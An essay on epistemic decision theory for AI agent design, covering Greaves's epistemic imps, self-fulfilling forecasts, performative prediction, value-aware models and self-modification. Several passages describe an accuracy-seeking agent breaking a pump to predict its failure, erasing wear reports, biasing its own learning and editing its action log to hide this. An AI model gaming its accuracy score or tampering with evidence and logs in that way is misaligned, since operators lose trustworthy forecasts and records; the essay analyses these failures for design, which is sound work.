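An agent can have a reason to corrupt its beliefs even when they are scored against the facts about the world and nothing interferes with its senses. We might try this kind of scoring because the prediction-seeking agent cheats by controlling its observations. It is similar to Hibbard's recommendation to base utilities on a model of the world.

Hilary Greaves published the best-known example in 2013. Konek and Levinstein set out the case in full and try to answer it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *q*, each of the ten has a 1 − *q*/2 chance of coming out to play. Emily must choose a credence about each of the eleven children.

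If she believes her eyes, *q* is 1 and each of the other children has a chance of 1/2 of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, her penalty for that belief is 1. But the other ten are then certain to come out, and she can predict this perfectly, so her total penalty is only 1.

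For credences in between, her best credence in each of the ten is the chance itself, so her expected total penalty is:

(1 − *q*)² + 10 × (1 − *q*/2)(*q*/2) = 1 + 3*q* − 1.5*q*²

This keeps falling as *q* goes from 1 to 0. Lowering *q* to 0.9 reduces it by only 0.015, but each further step reduces it by more, so if Emily lowered her belief a little at a time, she would have no reason to stop before 0.

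With *n* children in the summerhouse, honesty would give a total inaccuracy of *n*/4 and denial a total of 1, so denial is more accurate overall only when there are more than four children. Other measures of accuracy may need different numbers, but Konek and Levinstein note that a version of the case exists for every measure.

Neither protection described earlier helps Emily. She judges the bribe by the beliefs she has before taking it, and those beliefs are correct. The Brier score is proper, but that protects her credences only if, as Levinstein assumed, they don't affect the facts.

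An agent can also be in this position without mind-reading children if it can affect the things it predicts. It could cut its expected penalty from 0.21 to 0 by breaking a pump and then predicting the failure.

### Judging a belief and judging its adoption

Konek and Levinstein belong to the accuracy-first school, so they need to explain why Emily shouldn't take the bribe. Their answer starts from the difference in *direction of fit* between beliefs and desires. We should change our beliefs to match the world, while we change the world to match our desires.

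Konek and Levinstein take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in the shop, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective's notes say butter, the mistake is in the notes. Konek and Levinstein conclude that actions are good because of what they bring about, but beliefs are good because they fit the way things are. If God believed there was light when there was none, the belief would be inaccurate, even if it then caused light to exist.

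This gives two ways to evaluate a set of credences *b*. Both average the error of *b* over the ways the world might be, and they differ only in the weights.

- To evaluate *b* as a state, the agent weights each possibility by its present credence.
- To evaluate adopting *b* as an act, the agent weights each possibility by how likely it would be if the agent adopted *b*.

Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She gives a credence of 0 to the child in front of her and 1 to each of the other ten, for a penalty of 1. A credence of 1 in all eleven children would fit the world perfectly as it now stands, so it is a better state than her own. But adopting it would be a much worse act than keeping her current credences, because each of the ten would then have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would be 5.

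Konek and Levinstein say that an agent is epistemically irrational if it prefers, or given its evidence ought to prefer, other credences to its own when evaluating them as states. By this test, Emily is rational only if she is certain of the child she can see. They accept that taking the bribe gets her what she wants if all she wants is accuracy, but they count this as a practical success. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might also make your beliefs more accurate, but nobody thinks leaving the diary alone is epistemically irrational.

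The most useful part of their answer for agent designers is that an agent planning to be accurate is an ordinary planner with an unusual utility function, and it can corrupt its beliefs as other planners can.

Their test has a gap because, once Emily's credence in the child is 0, believing in the child looks inaccurate by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that she should rely on the chances she knows when they differ from her credences. They admit that the rule isn't fully general, since someone could construct a case in which she gains by being wrong about the chances as well. An agent that can edit its memory could create such a case for itself. The test can explain what is wrong with a corrupt belief, but it doesn't prevent the edit, and if the agent erased the evidence along with the belief, as the pump agent did with the wear reports, the test would have no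 evidence left to judge the belief against.

They apply the same test to other cases. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss dislikes confidence, so her chance is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. In a harsher version, the boss will certainly promote her if her credence is below 0.5 and certainly won't otherwise.

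| Case | Chance that results from a credence of *x* | Credence with the lowest expected error | Credences that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily, about the visible child | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | *x* | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Alice | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alice with the harsher boss | 1 if *x* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

(For Emily, the error is her total over all eleven children.)

In the last case Alice is irrational whatever she believes. Konek and Levinstein accept this and attribute it to the world. They point out that a machine could likewise make every practical choice irrational if it read our preferences and always paid more for the button we liked less.

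### Does ignoring the effects of a belief still serve accuracy?

If accuracy is what makes beliefs good, it seems odd to tell Emily to keep credences she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that rules of this kind can't be justified as ways of getting closer to the truth.

Her main example resembles Bob's. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Suppose your credence is currently 0.5. We can calculate the expected Brier penalty of different credences, with and without taking into account their effect on your chance of success.

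| Credence adopted | Expected penalty, ignoring effects | Expected penalty, counting effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The usual accuracy arguments use the middle column, where staying at 0.5 scores best. Yet you know in advance that either extreme would be perfectly accurate. The figure of 0.5 for full confidence includes the penalty for being fully confident and then falling over. That combination can't happen, because you would fall only if you lacked full confidence. Carr concludes that the middle column measures how well a list of numbers fits various possible worlds, including some in which nobody believes those numbers, rather than the expected accuracy of anyone's belief.

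Carr doesn't think you should therefore become certain. What the teacher told you favours neither success nor failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. It would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between. You might even have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that you are someone who stays uncertain in such situations.

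Counting the effects can also lead an agent to break the rules of probability. In a case that Carr adapts from the philosopher Michael Caie, you will manage the handstand only if your credence in success is no more than 0.5. The most accurate pair of credences is then 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, with a total penalty of 0.25. Any pair that adds up to 1 has a penalty of at least 0.5. Caie concludes that it can be rational to have credences that break the rules. Carr concludes instead that rationality doesn't require us to aim for true beliefs.

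So she keeps the rules that ignore a belief's effects but gives up the claim that they are a means to accuracy. This leaves the rules without a justification, and she doesn't offer a new one.

The problem extends beyond the examples of yoga teachers and imps, because an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs always affect their own accuracy. Suppose you are unsure which credence you will have in some proposition tomorrow. If tomorrow you were certain of whatever credence you had, you would be right. The rules that ignore effects nevertheless rank staying unsure above being certain. An agent that can modify itself needs many beliefs about its own beliefs.

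Konek and Levinstein reply to Carr with an analogy. You could guarantee that your partner wants her birthday present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Or you could pay attention to what she likes and buy that. The second strategy may produce a worse match, but it does so in the right way. They say their test is a means to accuracy in the same sense, provided the agent achieves accuracy by fitting its credences to the world.

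The reply is appealing but concedes a lot. The socks match your partner's wishes as well as any other present would, so something else must explain what is wrong with the pill. If accuracy were all that mattered about beliefs, it wouldn't matter how an agent achieved it.

The pragmatic view can supply the missing reason, at least for agents that people build. Someone who wants working pumps has an excellent practical reason to prefer a predictor that adjusts its credences to match the pumps over one that alters the pumps to match its credences. This won't satisfy Carr, who wants a justification that doesn't depend on anyone's practical goals.

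### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose we build a system that never considers its own influence. It corrects its credences by comparing them with what happens, and it makes no plans. It won't take Emily's bribe or sabotage a pump, but its forecasts may still affect the world.

Imagine that depositors read a system's forecasts about whether there will be a run on their bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, most of them stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.9. A *fixed point* is a prediction that comes out correct once the world has reacted to it. Here there are two, 0.1 and 0.9, and their expected penalties are the same:

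- Forecasting 0.1: 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- Forecasting 0.9: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between the two fixed points, but the depositors would care which one occurs. If a run costs 1,000, the expected loss is 100 at the first and 900 at the second.

The system's final forecast depends on its first one. If it first forecasts 0.4, it will see runs about one time in ten and gradually lower its forecast to 0.1. If it first forecasts 0.6, it will see runs about nine times in ten and raise its forecast to 0.9. Either way, it will have an excellent record, and nothing in the record will show that a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

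An agent that planned to be accurate could be worse. Suppose the calm depositors are slightly more nervous, so a low forecast makes the chance of a run 0.2. The fixed points are now 0.2 and 0.9, with expected penalties of 0.16 and 0.09. The planner would forecast 0.9 and help to cause the run, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of a run is 0.9 than when it is 0.2.

At least one fixed point exists if the chance changes continuously with the forecast. The graph of the chance against the forecast is then an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the chance jumps, the graph can skip over the diagonal, as it does with Alice's harsher boss.

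### Scoring forecasts that affect outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts. Such a prediction is *stable* if it is the best one for the data that result from it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *optimal* if no other prediction would have a lower expected error when each is judged on the data it would produce.

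Suppose depositors react gradually, and a forecast of *x* makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.2*x*. If a bank starts with a forecast of 0.8 and repeatedly replaces it with the observed frequency of runs, its next forecasts are 0.36, 0.272 and 0.254, and they continue towards 0.25. Only a forecast of 0.25 is stable, since 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

It isn't the optimal one. If *f* is the chance that results from the forecast, the expected Brier penalty is:

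(*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the chance is 0.5. A forecaster that ignores its influence tries to reduce only the first part, but one that plans can try to reduce both.

| Forecast | Resulting chance | Distance from the chance, squared | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
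|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The planner forecasts 0.167 while knowing that the chance of a run will be about 0.233, because a lower forecast calms the depositors and makes it easier to predict that no run will happen. The gap between forecast and chance grows with the forecaster's influence. If the chance were 0.2 + 0.5*x*, the honest forecast would be 0.4, with an expected penalty of 0.24. The planner would instead forecast 0, knowing that the chance would still be 0.2, because this lowers the expected penalty to 0.20.

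Switching to a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster moves slightly away from a fixed point, the mismatch between forecast and chance adds very little expected inaccuracy, because for any given chance a proper rule minimizes expected inaccuracy when the forecast matches it. But the move also changes the chance, and with it how unpredictable the event is. When the rule and the depositors' reaction are both smooth, a small enough move toward a more predictable event reduces expected inaccuracy by more than the mismatch adds. The exceptions are fixed points where small changes in the forecast don't affect the chance, as in the first bank example, and the one credence at which unpredictability peaks.

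How the forecaster learns therefore matters as much as how we score it. A system that learns by correcting each forecast towards the outcome treats the outcome as given, so it isn't rewarded for making the outcome easier to predict. Selecting between whole systems by their accuracy can reward this.

Suppose a trainer assigns one forecaster to each of a hundred cities, in the version where the fixed points are 0.2 and 0.9. Half the forecasters start low and half start high. If the trainer keeps those with the lowest average error, most of the survivors will come from cities that had bank runs. The trainer selected for influence by selecting on accuracy, even though none of the forecasters planned anything or considered its own influence.

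### Is choosing a fixed point a matter of value?

Demski proposed that trainers should be able to correct every part of a system. He and a reader of the proposal discussed whether aiming at accuracy protects beliefs from corruption. The reader suggested calling a system purely epistemic if its corrections depend on whether things are true, and never on whether they are good.

Suppose we connect such a system to machinery that carries out whatever it predicts about its own actions. Whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, the prediction comes true, so neither prediction leads to a correction. The reader thinks the human brain has a system like this, and that a separate system, which judges expectations as good or bad, determines which prediction it makes. On this view, choosing among these self-fulfilling predictions, or fixed points, means choosing preferences and doesn't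 interfere with beliefs at all.

The bank example supports the reader's distinction. If a trainer set the forecast to 0, outcomes would push it back up to 0.1, but if the trainer moved it from 0.9 to 0.1, it would stay there. The reader's earlier objection to instilling false beliefs therefore doesn't apply to choosing between fixed points.

Demski prefers a stricter definition. A purely epistemic system would optimise only for accuracy, and it would fit its beliefs to the world without fitting the world to its beliefs. It would therefore have to ignore the effects of its own predictions. He thinks such a system would be relatively safe but doesn't recommend it, because if people came to trust it widely, it could inadvertently make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He would rather have systems tell their users when any of several predictions would come true if made, and leave the important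 choices to them, though he thinks a system would still have to take some responsibility for choosing well.

They also disagree about whether training on truth alone can prevent planning. Demski argues that if a system can consider a rich enough range of hypotheses, some of them will behave like agents. These could learn to use their predictions as actions while still predicting well, so feedback about accuracy couldn't rule them out. The reader replies that the part that forms beliefs could use a more limited kind of model, such as a network of linked probabilities, instead of considering arbitrary programs. This would avoid the problem if a limited model were capable enough, which the exchange doesn't settle.

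Demski and the reader both think that something should choose deliberately between fixed points, so they are closer on the main question than they first appear. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 fit the evidence and satisfy the scoring rule equally well, so any reason to prefer 0.1 has to come from what someone wants. The reader is right that this makes the choice a matter of value. But the choice also settles what the system believes, which is why Demski treats some beliefs as decisions.

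One way to combine the two considerations is to allow only credences that would be accurate if the agent held them, and then let the agent choose among them according to its values. This rule gives 0.1 for the bank and excludes a forecast of 0, however much the depositors would like one. It also rules out Emily's bribe, because a credence of 0 in the visible child is false whatever the imps do. But every credence Bob could have would match his chances, so his wish to reach the other side would completely determine his belief. He would become certain, correctly, that he would succeed.

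### What each position has to change

Giving the epistemic layer a better goal, such as accuracy, is not enough to insulate it. If the layer chooses actions to improve its accuracy, it has the same reasons to tamper as any other planner, so the barrier has to exclude planning for accuracy as well as for utility. The layer should not choose what to publish or which observations to receive. Designers also need to be careful about selecting whole systems by their track records, because this can reward influence that nobody intended.

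An insulated agent can still handle the bank well. Its epistemic layer can supply two conditional credences, that a low forecast would make the chance of a run 0.1 and that a high one would make it 0.9. The agent then uses its instrumental layer to choose which forecast to publish, as it would choose any other action. Once it has published the low forecast, the evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in a run, so the agent can adopt that credence without altering a belief to suit its wishes.

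This works because the depositors react to what the agent publishes. But Bob's chances depend on how confident he actually is, and the imps read Emily's mind. In these two cases the instrumental layer can't get the benefit without changing the credences in the epistemic layer. An insulated Bob would have to jump with whatever credence he started with, even if it was 0.1 and a credence of 1 would have made him safe. A designer might still accept this drawback of insulation to keep out many pleasant but false beliefs.

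On the pragmatic view, usefulness and accuracy no longer neatly agree when forecasts are self-fulfilling. At the bad fixed point, 0.9 is the right credence for every decision that takes the danger of a run as given, such as whether to withdraw your savings. But holding and publishing that credence leads to an extra loss of 800. A pragmatist can simply count this loss and choose 0.1.

But the same reasoning can support false beliefs. If a forecast of exactly 0 would calm depositors further and reduce the chance of a run to 0.05, it would be wrong but would save another 50 on average. A pragmatist who wants to avoid this has to defend a general procedure for forming beliefs and follow it even when a particular false belief would have better results.

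The best cases for treating beliefs as decisions are those where several beliefs would each prove correct if held, because evidence can't settle which to hold. Reisner's scanner was such a case, since it made expectations of both 2 and −2 correct. Rinard's patient is not, because her certainty would improve her chances but still overstate them. Someone could use values to choose between beliefs that would each prove correct and still refuse to use them to support a belief like hers.

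## Whether values may choose what to think about

Every agent with limited time has to decide what to think about, and the obvious way to decide is by what it values. Demski's first complaint about his own two-layer design was that it seems to forbid this, because letting values influence the epistemic layer might corrupt it. The problem gets worse if we also stop the epistemic layer from choosing its own observations, to keep it from seeking out whatever is easiest to predict, because then neither layer can direct the agent's sensors.

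The natural rule is that an agent may use its values to choose which questions to think about, but not to choose its answers. This rule works perfectly for an ideal reasoner, but less well for agents with poor memories or small models.

### Designing an inquiry to get a particular answer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge has a credence of 0.3 in guilt and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full result.

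An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones:

- The result is incriminating with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the judge's credence rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.
- Otherwise, with probability 0.4, her credence falls to 0.

She convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. But her credence in guilt still averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. It must, because the probability of each result times her credence in guilt after seeing it is the probability of that result and guilt together, and these products add up to the original probability of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only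 constraint. For any spread of credences with the right average, some investigation will produce it.

An agent could do the same to itself. Suppose the pump agent hates paying for repairs and wants its credence that the pump will fail to end up at 0.1 or below as often as possible. Its best choice is a test that passes every sound pump and about 26% of the pumps that will fail.

| Test | Credence in failure afterwards | Average credence | Average loss |
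|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Perfect | 1 (30% of the time) or 0 (70%) | 0.3 | 3 |
| Like the prosecutor's | 0.5 (60%) or 0 (40%) | 0.3 | 6 |
| Most often reassuring | 1 (22%) or 0.1 (78%) | 0.3 | 10 |

The reassuring test doesn't mislead the agent, but it is useless, because a credence of exactly 0.1 makes waiting no better than repairing. If all the tests were free, an agent that cared about its actual losses would choose the perfect one.

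In a more familiar version, Derek Parfit suggested that someone who wanted to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, replies that such a reader already expects the believers to make a good case. A book should raise the reader's confidence only if it is more convincing than expected, and lower it if less convincing. A juror who has heard only the prosecution makes a similar allowance. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the agent expects it, on average, to increase the evidence for that claim, and he argues that nobody can knowingly bias their own inquiry in this sense.

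People can't raise their expected credence by choosing when to stop inquiring. Salow considers someone who wants strong evidence that they are popular and decides to keep inquiring until their evidence supports this to a degree above 0.9. This plan makes them more likely to get such evidence, but the inquiry can still be unbiased. If they start with a credence of 0.7, they can reach 0.9 at most 78% of the time (0.7/0.9), and their credence in the other cases must be low enough to keep the average at 0.7.

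Salow sets aside cases where people lose information, such as asking a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, knowing that you will have forgotten the request by then. He also shows that his conclusion holds if and only if a controversial principle does, namely that an agent's evidence always determines what is and isn't part of that evidence. To satisfy this principle, a program would need something like a complete and reliable log of its observations, which a program that can rewrite its memory may not have.

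### Stopping at good news and forgetting

Suppose the pump agent has a gauge that gives the right reading four times in five. It takes up to three independent readings and stops as soon as it gets a good one. Starting from 0.3, a single good reading lowers its credence in failure to:

(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.097

This is just low enough for the agent to wait. If the first reading is bad and the second is good, they cancel out and the credence returns to 0.3. The credence is 0.63 after two bad readings and a good one, and 0.96 after three bad readings. An agent that remembers everything will therefore wait only if the first reading was good.

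Now suppose the agent forgets any bad readings that came before a good one, and forgets that it kept testing until it got a good one. It will treat the good reading as the only one it took. At least one of the three readings will be good for 99% of sound pumps, but also for 49% of the pumps that will fail. For 84% of all pumps, the agent ends up with a credence of 0.097 that the pump will fail, but 17% of those pumps actually do.

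| What the agent remembers after a good reading | Its credence in failure | Average credence over all pumps | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 0.097, 0.3 or 0.63 | 0.3 | 9.8 |
| The good reading and its stopping rule | 0.17 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Only the good reading | 0.097 | 0.235 | 16.2 |

The forgetful agent would have done better to repair every pump without looking at the gauge, at a cost of 10 each. With no limit on the number of readings, it would eventually get a good one for every pump. It would then have a credence of 0.097 that any given pump will fail, never repair anything, and lose 30 on average.

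The middle row, the most useful for a designer, shows an agent that has lost the bad readings but remembers its stopping rule. It can work out that a good result means a 17% chance of failure. It has learned too little to avoid the repair bill, but its beliefs aren't biased. Most of the damage comes from an agent forgetting how it chose its evidence.

### When choosing the question changes the answer

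A limited model creates a different problem, even for an agent with a perfect memory. Suppose old pumps fail 30% of the time and new ones 2% of the time, the two kinds are equally common, and the agent can store only one failure probability for both. The most accurate number is 0.16, but an agent that cares only about old pumps does better with 0.3. Its values have raised its credence that a new pump will fail from 0.16 to 0.3 without any new evidence.

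Some machine-learning researchers deliberately let values shape what a model learns. In decision-focused learning, they train a model to reduce the cost of decisions based on its predictions, rather than the error in those predictions. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a measure of travel conditions that runs from 0 to 8. The true costs are equal when this measure is about 1. The straight line that best fits the data puts that point at 4, so a driver who relies on it will often take the wrong route. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the point in the right place, and leads to nearly optimal choices.

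Liu also recommends collecting data where the measure is between 0 and 2, because above 4 the better route is already obvious. This only affects which question to investigate, and an epistemic layer could accept the extra data without any risk to its accuracy. Choosing the worse-fitting line, however, means accepting wrong predictions over much of the range because the driver doesn't need predictions there.

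Liu explains that decision-focused training can beat ordinary training when none of the available models is correct. If one of them is correct, decision-focused training can learn more slowly, because looking only at decisions discards much of the information in the data. So the case for letting values shape an agent's beliefs depends on the agent being limited to models that are too simple, as most agents are.

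### Models that are right about value

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding idea is *value equivalence*, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It uses the *Bellman update*, a standard way for an agent to re-estimate how good a situation is by looking one step ahead:

new value of *s* = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + *γv*(*S*′)]

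Here *A* is the action that the agent's policy picks in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, *S*′ is the situation that follows, *v* is the current estimate of its value, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates for every policy and estimate in that set.

Such models can be very wrong about what will happen. Suppose a neglected pump holds with probability 0.7, leaks with probability 0.25, and seizes up with probability 0.05, and either failure has value −100. Ignoring the discount, the expected value of waiting is −30. A model in which pumps never leak but seize up with probability 0.3 also gives −30. So does a model in which every neglected pump ends up running badly, if the agent values that outcome at −30. For this choice, all three models are equally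 good, and the agent can use whichever is easiest to learn.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict what happens next, in simple simulated tasks such as catching a falling object. The value-equivalent models led to better behaviour, especially when they had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero plans with a model that it trains to predict rewards, values and its own moves, but not what it will observe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this approach as accepting errors about observations as long as the model is right about value.

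### What goes wrong when the goal changes

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay for pumps that seize up, but not for leaks. Waiting then costs 25 on average, so the agent should still pay 10 for the repair. But if its model leaves out leaks, the agent will expect waiting to cost nothing. An agent with an accurate model could recalculate using the new costs, but this one has to learn about pumps again. The driver has the same problem if the price of the fixed route changes, because the badly fitting line was right only about where the cost crosses 1.

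An agent with more goals has less room for such errors. To predict the original costs correctly, a model only has to put the total probability of a failure at 0.3. To predict the insured costs as well, it must also have the correct probability of a leak, which then determines the probability of seizing up. Grimm and colleagues prove that as we add policies and value estimates, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left. In a world with ten situations and two actions, for example, two suitably different policies and ten suitably different value estimates are enough. This is close to Levinstein's result that an agent facing decisions with many different thresholds has a practical reason to keep its credence accurate.

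*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the agent's behaviour. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently diverse set of goals, including multi-step ones, must have learned an accurate predictive model, which we can extract from its choices. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is good at only a few things. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that even general agents do better at some tasks than others, and proposes checking their models one transition at a time. Such a check could show that a pump agent's model is accurate about wear but not about leaks.

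*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reported a related weakness in earlier experiments with MuZero agents trained on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout. The further a policy was from the one that had collected the training data, the worse the agents' models were at predicting its value. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours familiar moves. The experiments changed the policy and not the goal, but a new goal usually calls for unfamiliar behaviour.

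Retraining can help when the environment changes. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) extends decision-focused learning to changing environments, where the agent predicts its costs, acts, and then updates its model once it sees the actual costs. The paper gives the first provable guarantees for this setting, but an agent that learns this way may suffer losses from some mistakes before it adapts.

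### Errors that appear even when the goal stays the same

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in a family of training methods that includes MuZero's. These methods penalise the squared difference between the value of an outcome the model generates and the value of what really happened. This can go wrong if the model generates outcomes at random.

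Suppose pumps only hold or fail, and the model generates a failure with probability *q*. There is a penalty whenever the generated outcome differs from the real one, which happens with probability:

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This is lowest when *q* is 0, so training would make the model certain that the pump will hold. If seven pumps in ten failed, the model would instead become certain of failure, so the error isn't wishful thinking. It arises because the penalty is not a proper scoring rule. Voelcker and colleagues correct the penalty by subtracting the variance of the values that the model generates, which makes 0.3 the best *q* in this example.

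The flaw doesn't affect deterministic models such as MuZero's own. But an agent that trains its beliefs on their usefulness can learn a false probability, even with the right goal and plenty of data, if its measure of usefulness doesn't meet the same mathematical conditions as a measure of accuracy.

### Limited influence and transparency

A reader of Demski's essay proposed to let values have some influence on beliefs while making corruption difficult, and Demski accepted the proposal. The reader thinks that human brains do this in several ways. What we want affects where we look, what we read and who we talk to. It also affects which memories we replay and, through a signal involving the chemical acetylcholine, how strongly we learn from an experience. Every correction still moves our predictions towards what happened, but the corrections are tiny when accuracy is useless and large when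 it matters. Built-in processes that we can't easily switch off also mark some things as important.

The reader offers this as a sketch and doesn't cite evidence for it, but we can check whether the design would work. Suppose the pump agent corrects its credence after each pump by moving it a fraction of the way towards 1 if the pump failed and towards 0 if it held. If the fraction is the same in both cases, the credence will hover around 0.3. A larger fraction only makes it respond faster. But if the agent moves twice as far when a pump holds, its credence will settle where the two pulls balance:

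0.3 × (1 − *q*) = 0.7 × 2*q*

This gives a credence of about 0.18. If the agent moves its credence five times as far after good news, the credence falls to about 0.08, and the agent stops repairing pumps. Replaying memories of good news more often than memories of bad news has the same effect. So values may safely set how much the agent learns about pumps, but not how much it learns from a failure compared with a success.

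An instrumental layer that controlled the rate of learning might find this loophole. Demski wanted the epistemic layer to have access to the instrumental layer's plans, which would help here. In his reply to the reader, he gives the example of a logical inductor, the market of traders from his proposal for complete feedback. An instrumental reasoner that relied on a logical inductor couldn't reliably fool it, because the inductor would have access to the reasoner's plans and compensate for them. For example, if the plans showed that the agent replayed successes twice as often as failures, the epistemic layer could count each replayed failure double and get back to 0.3.

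Even when compensation removes a bias, it can't recover the lost evidence. The agent that remembered its stopping rule had the right average credence but had still lost the bad readings, so it paid for repairs it could otherwise have avoided. If the instrumental layer erased every report about a pump, a well-informed epistemic layer could at best return to the credence it had before the reports.

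Demski's reply also assumes that nothing tampers with the hardware or the inputs. He says it would help to have a strong guarantee that the epistemic layer can see what the instrumental layer is doing, but he doesn't explain how to get one. Without it, an instrumental layer that could edit the log of its own actions could bias the evidence and hide that it had done so.

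## Whether a self-improving agent would keep its beliefs accurate

A designer can give an epistemic layer access to the instrumental layer's plans, but an agent that can rewrite itself might remove that safeguard and any others. *Self-modification* is any action by which an agent changes its own beliefs, values or decision procedure. A self-improving agent will modify itself repeatedly, so its beliefs will probably stay accurate only if it wants them to.

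There is a simple argument that a self-improving agent would keep its beliefs accurate. Suppose the pump agent wants working pumps and low bills, and it considers a rewrite that would make its successor certain that worn pumps never fail. Given its present beliefs, the agent would judge this to be as bad as erasing the wear reports, because the successor would never repair anything, so it would reject the rewrite. For the same reason, it would welcome a rewrite that made it better at reading gauges.

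The argument works only if the agent's goals are about the pumps rather than its own readings or beliefs, and its beliefs affect the world only through its actions.

### What a free test is worth

So far, the agent has only turned down an obviously harmful belief, but it also has a reason to seek out the truth. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it decides.

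For example, if the perfect test for pumps is free, it raises the agent's expected utility from −10 to −3, because the agent then repairs only the three pumps in ten that would fail.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, gives the general form:

Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *p*(*E*) × max<sub>*f*</sub> EU(*f*, given *E*) ≥ max<sub>*f*</sub> EU(*f*)

Here *E* is a possible result of the test, *p*(*E*) is the agent's credence that it will get that result, and *f* is an action. The right side is the expected utility of deciding now, and the left side is the expected utility of deciding after the test. The inequality holds because an agent that takes the test could ignore the result and do what looked best beforehand, which is worth as much on average as deciding now. Choosing the best action after each result does at least as well. The test raises expected utility unless one action is best whatever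 the result, as with the reassuring test that never made waiting better than repairing.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this idea to before Good, in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the idea to evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making the agent certain of anything.

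The same reasoning applies to how a successor should learn. To *conditionalize* is to adopt, after learning *E*, the credences you previously had on the supposition that *E* was true. The agent expects a successor that conditionalizes to do best after each test result, because it will pick the action the agent would now recommend for that result. A successor that treated every failed test as a pass would raise the expected loss from 3 to 30. An agent that cares only about pumps and bills therefore has a reason to keep its sensors, memory and way of learning working well.

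The theorem has several conditions, and self-modification puts pressure on most of them:

- The information costs nothing, either in time or in distress.
- The agent's utilities stay the same after it learns.
- Its choice of action doesn't affect which state the world is in.
- It is certain that it will conditionalize.

Good later pointed out that his argument fails when you are deciding whether someone else should learn something before they make a choice. This applies to a successor with different goals, because it may use what it learns in ways the original agent wouldn't want.

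Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false and that the sound advice is to make your action depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it makes your action depend on the answer. In the pump case, the gain of 7 comes from repairing the right pumps, and a valve that automatically replaced failing parts would produce the same gain without any beliefs.

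### When an agent doubts its own reactions

Neth's main objection is to the last condition. Suppose a charming stranger at a racetrack offers to tell you which horse will win. If you suspect that the stranger will talk you into a bad bet, you may do better to place your bet before listening, even though you would be free to ignore the advice.

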